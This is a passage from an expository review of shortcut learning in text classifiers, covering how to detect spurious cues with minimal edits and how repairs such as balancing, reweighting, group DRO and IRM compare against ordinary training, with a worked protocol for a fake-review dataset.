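Averages can hide failures too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a program to find subsets of standard benchmarks in which this pattern does not hold. Such a search could find some subsets by chance, but the examples in these had related meanings, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A developer should therefore report the score for each held-out source as well as the average.

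### Editing one thing at a time

Minimally edited pairs, often called contrast sets, test which features a classifier uses. Researchers change one property of a text and compare the predictions before and after. The prediction should stay the same if the edit changes a cue but not the correct label, as when Al Ali and colleagues replaced non-breaking spaces. It should change if the edit changes the label but not the style, as when Xiao and Mayer altered the facts in Reuters excerpts.

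According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Srikanth and Rudinger proposed such edits in 2022 to find out whether inference models with access to both sentences still relied on the hypothesis alone. The pipeline UNMASK, by Ravuru and Srivastava, automates the search for cues as well as the edits:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a yes-or-no test that a program can run, such as whether the hypothesis contains "never".
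2. The program runs every test on the data. It keeps patterns with a significant link to a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. It checks examples that have the pattern but a different label, to see whether the classifier gives the associated label too often.
4. The pipeline edits each surviving pattern out, as described earlier, and a second language model checks that the correct answer is still the same.

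The last two steps can overturn a conclusion from the first two. Pairing a premise that contained "always" or "every" with a hypothesis that contained "never" or "no" multiplied the odds of contradiction by ten, yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa depended on this pattern. On film reviews, where the strongest patterns were words of praise or blame, the edits barely changed the predictions for any of the 13 patterns tested.

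When Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. An edit can also change other properties of a text, and the pipeline often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic and style among the biases the pipeline cannot find, because no simple yes-or-no test captures them.

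That limit is less serious for a classifier with hand-engineered features, since someone has already written each feature as a program. Editing one feature at a time is harder, because splitting a long sentence in two, for example, changes the average sentence length, the punctuation count and the readability score together. Even if a cue survives this test, the classifier may also rely on others that nobody has edited.

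### Why importance scores can mislead

Instead of editing texts, developers often score how important each feature was to a prediction, using a method such as SHAP, which Pudasaini and colleagues applied to their detectors. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores reveal what a network has learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three sets of photographs. In the first set, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, and the third had no watermarks. The table gives the AUCs.

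| Training photographs | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark equally common | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Watermark equally common | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first row shows a shortcut, since performance fell when the watermark stopped predicting the label. The importance scores hardly reflected this. All five scoring methods marked the watermark as important in all three kinds of network, including those trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained over 45% of the variation in the watermark's importance, while its link to a class in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detecting filter, which uses no information from any network, produced similar maps.

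A list of stylistic measurements has no visible edges, so this result does not transfer directly. But Clark and colleagues also discuss a problem that does. A feature can be useful without any link to the label if it cancels noise in another feature. Suppose human texts have more punctuation per 100 words than machine texts, both classes have the same range of lengths, and the classifier receives only raw counts. It could compute

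punctuation marks − 0.17 × words

and label a text "human" if the result is above zero. Length says nothing about the label here, but it gets a large weight, and an importance score would rank it highly. A developer might then wrongly conclude that the classifier had learned length as a shortcut. Removing the word count would make the classifier worse and more dependent on length, because longer texts have more punctuation.

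### Repairing the data

The most direct repair is matched collection, gathering both classes by the same procedure so that provenance cannot predict the label. The watermark experiment illustrates the gain. When the watermark was uninformative at test time, networks trained on evenly watermarked photographs had an AUC of 0.886, against 0.790 for those trained on unevenly watermarked ones. The evenly trained networks did worse when tested on the uneven photographs (0.887 against 0.923), so a developer who looked only at the usual score would have rejected the repair.

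For text, matching can mean using the same authors, prompts, period and file format for both classes. Matching removes only the differences the collector thought of. The Gutenberg benchmark has matched publication dates, but its builders missed a change in the library's web links.

Balancing repairs a dataset after collection by adding or removing examples. VQA, a dataset of questions about pictures, had many questions that a program could answer without the picture. Its second version pairs each question with another picture that requires a different answer. Adversarial filtering removes the examples that a model solves easily. Filtering made the multiple-choice dataset SWAG hard enough that the first baselines scored 59%, but BERT soon scored 86%.

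Schwartz and Stanovsky interpret such figures as an arms race, in which stricter filters lead to larger models that find subtler correlations. The figures alone can't establish this, because BERT may also have been better at the intended task. They also argue that balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn, which does not depend on the figures.

They accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation, but they object to balancing everything. This objection is weaker when a developer balances only one known nuisance, such as publisher or length. Balancing by publisher requires examples of both labels from each publisher, and ISOT has no publisher with both.

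As a related repair, authorship researchers mask words that reveal a text's topic. Text distortion replaces rarer words with a placeholder and keeps common words, capitals and punctuation. *POSNoise* (2020) describes a more selective version that keeps listed function words and replaces topic words with a symbol for their word class, so "house" and "music" both become "#".

*Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) reports that text distortion raised accuracy in a corpus of *Guardian* articles from 66.2% to 75.1% on new topics and from 39.4% to 58.9% on new genres. It lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on another corpus, where the topics were the same in training and testing. Masking can also remove evidence of who wrote a text. In one test that involved searching across genres for texts by the same author, masking lowered the share of successful searches from 22.5% to 19.9%. Most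 of the results in *POSNoise* are lower than those for unmasked text.

Masking addresses topic shortcuts, but most stylistic shortcuts would survive it. *Syllabic Quantity Patterns as Rhythmic Features for Latin Authorship Attribution* (2021) notes that text distortion, a form of masking, preserves sentence lengths, word lengths and function words. Masking also suits some classifiers better than others. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) applied the masking method *POSNoise* only to methods without neural networks, because pretrained networks depend on the meanings of the words it removes.

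### Repairing the training

Reweighting by group changes how much each text counts, but not the texts themselves. In the earlier collection of 1,000 texts, style matched the label in 950 and content in 800. If each of the 50 exceptions to style counts 19 times, together they count as much as the other 950. Style then matches the label in half of the reweighted collection, so its best weight in a logistic regression is ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, while content keeps its weight of 1.39. The classifier's accuracy on the original collection falls from 95% to 80%, but it stays at 80% on texts whose style doesn't match the label.

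This makes the estimates noisier. A standard measure of how many equally weighted texts would be as informative is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,900² / 19,000 = 190

so the 1,000 texts are worth about 190.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight during training to whichever group has the largest error at the time. On the Squares dataset, it raised average accuracy across groups from 51.1% to 61.3%, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). A method that used no group labels reached 94.5%.

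Ravuru and Srivastava got a larger gain from group weights on text. They combined the weights with a method that trains the main model alongside a weak model of the known cues, so that the main model learns what the cues don't explain. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a set of inference examples designed to defeat shortcuts based on shared words.

Last-layer retraining is based on the assumption that a network has already learned good features but weights them badly. The developer freezes the rest of the network and fits a new logistic regression to its features, using data with equal numbers of examples from each group. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on online comments, balancing groups defined by the surface patterns their pipeline had found. They then tested the models on 16 groups, defined by whether a comment was toxic and which of eight identities it mentioned. BERT's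 accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. In the inference task, the same repair did not help RoBERTa, and BERT lost 3.4 points on familiar data.

According to *BiasFlow* (2026), a model's earlier layers may still represent the cue even when its accuracy on the worst group is high. A logistic regression on hand-engineered features has no earlier layers, so this repair amounts to refitting the classifier on balanced data.

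Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains on data from several environments and penalises features whose best weights differ between them. It would tend to reject the raw punctuation count, whose best cut-off differs greatly between PAN and COLING, and to penalise punctuation per 100 words less.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested IRM on handwritten digits whose colour was linked to the label to a degree that varied between environments. When the settings for both methods were chosen using labelled data from the test environment, IRM reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. When the settings were chosen using only the training environments, IRM reached 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%.

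### When a repair moves the shortcut

These repairs all act on cues or groups that someone has identified, or on differences between the available environments. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested what happens when a dataset also contains a cue that nobody has noticed. They built six tasks in which a relevant feature always determined the label, and added two spurious cues. The first was a particular word or number linked to the label, and the second was a match between the two inputs. They then corrected BERT for the first cue only.

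The table shows the effect of reweighting on four of the tasks. For each cue, it gives the probability that the model's answer agrees with the cue, so 0.5 means the cue has no influence.

| Task | Known cue, before and after | Hidden cue, before and after | Accuracy without cues, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 0.99 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.59 | 94.5% / 94.0% |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 67.6% / 67.1% |
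| Apply "and" and "or" | 0.85 / 0.49 | 0.64 / 0.90 | 100% / 99.7% |
| Work out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.92 / 0.47 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 50.2% / 51.1% |

Reweighting removed the known cue's influence every time, so a developer who tested only for that cue would have concluded that the repair worked. But the model relied more on the hidden cue, and it got no better at three of the four tasks and only 0.9 points better at the other. The shift towards the hidden cue was smallest for comparing numbers, which BERT could already do well. However, the model could also do the third task almost perfectly when no cue was present, and it still followed the hidden cue 90% of the time when there was one.

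Ravichander and colleagues conclude that debiasing consistently increases reliance on the hidden cue. Their figures support this for reweighting and one other method, but a third method increased it in only three of the six tasks. The datasets are artificial, and each has just two cues. Real datasets probably have more, which gives a model more cues to rely on instead.

### Specialised methods against ordinary training

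Domain generalisation methods train on several collections of data, or domains, and aim to do well on a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight such methods with ordinary training, which pools the domains and minimises the average error. They gave every method the same network, data and number of tuning attempts, and trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets. The table shows average accuracy on domains left out of training.

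| Method | Tuned on training domains | Tuned on the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| CORAL (aligns feature averages and correlations across domains) | 67.2% | 69.1% |

When all methods were tuned the same way, none beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that larger networks, careful tuning and random changes to the training pictures made ordinary training perform much better than it had in earlier papers. They don't claim that the other methods can never help.

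Later comparisons are less one-sided. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and sensor data. They describe the gains from specialised methods as marginal. That description fits sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%, but it fits motor fault diagnosis less well, where the figures were 78.2% and 69.9%. It is also difficult to know which method to choose, because one that led several of the comparisons on kitchen videos came last on the motors, below ordinary training.

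*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found that no alternative did significantly better than ordinary training on data from new collections, and several did worse. By contrast, *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports gains of 2.7 to 5.9 points over ordinary training on three image datasets, though earlier methods had already achieved most of that improvement. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists a 2025 method at 86.5% on the image dataset PACS, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training, 84.4% for group DRO and 83.5% for IRM. These scores come from different papers, so a one-point difference means little.

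If Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues are right that many benchmarks contain no harmful change in a shortcut, these averages are a poor test of repairs for shortcuts. The averages also don't show that ordinary training is safe when a shortcut does change. The shortcut does change in the coloured digits, and IRM had a clear advantage there, but only for someone who already had labelled examples from the new environment. None of these benchmarks tests hand-engineered features of writing style.

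### A protocol for one dataset

Suppose a developer has 5,000 product reviews from ten websites, half of them labelled fake. A random forest with 20 stylistic features correctly labels 95% of the held-out reviews in a random split. The numbers below are invented to show how the tests work together.

1. Count the labels for each source. Say each site has 500 reviews. Two sites have only fake reviews and two have only real ones. In the other six, 80% of the reviews have one label and 20% the other, with three sites leaning each way. If all ten sites had a single label, as in ISOT, the developer would need to collect more texts before going further.
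2. Run the cheap baselines. Guessing each site's commonest label is right for 2,000 + 2,400 = 4,400 reviews, or 88%, so most of the forest's success could come from recognising sites. A one-question tree and a classifier using only length may reveal a more specific cue.
3. Hold out each of the six mixed sites in turn. Balanced accuracy is the right measure, because always giving a site's commonest label would be 80% accurate. Say the forest averages 0.68 on sites it has not seen, and forests trained and tested within a single site average 0.78. The gap of ten points is a better estimate of what fails to transfer than the fall from 95%, though it may be too small, because the single-site forests had less training data.
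4. Compare the features across the training sites. Drop those whose link to the label changes direction, and replace raw counts with rates if texts differ in length. Repeat this selection in every round without looking at the held-out site.
5. Balance the sources. Leave out the single-label sites and count each review with the rarer label four times in the other six. The site then no longer predicts the label. Run steps 2 and 3 again, and include cues that the balancing did not target.
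6. Edit about 100 reviews without changing who wrote them or why, for example by merging paragraphs or splitting long sentences. Count how many predictions change after each kind of edit.
7. Collect 200 reviews from new sites, with both labels from each site, and test the final classifier on them once. If it gets 75% right, the margin of error is about six points either way. Report this score separately for each site, next to the score from the random split.
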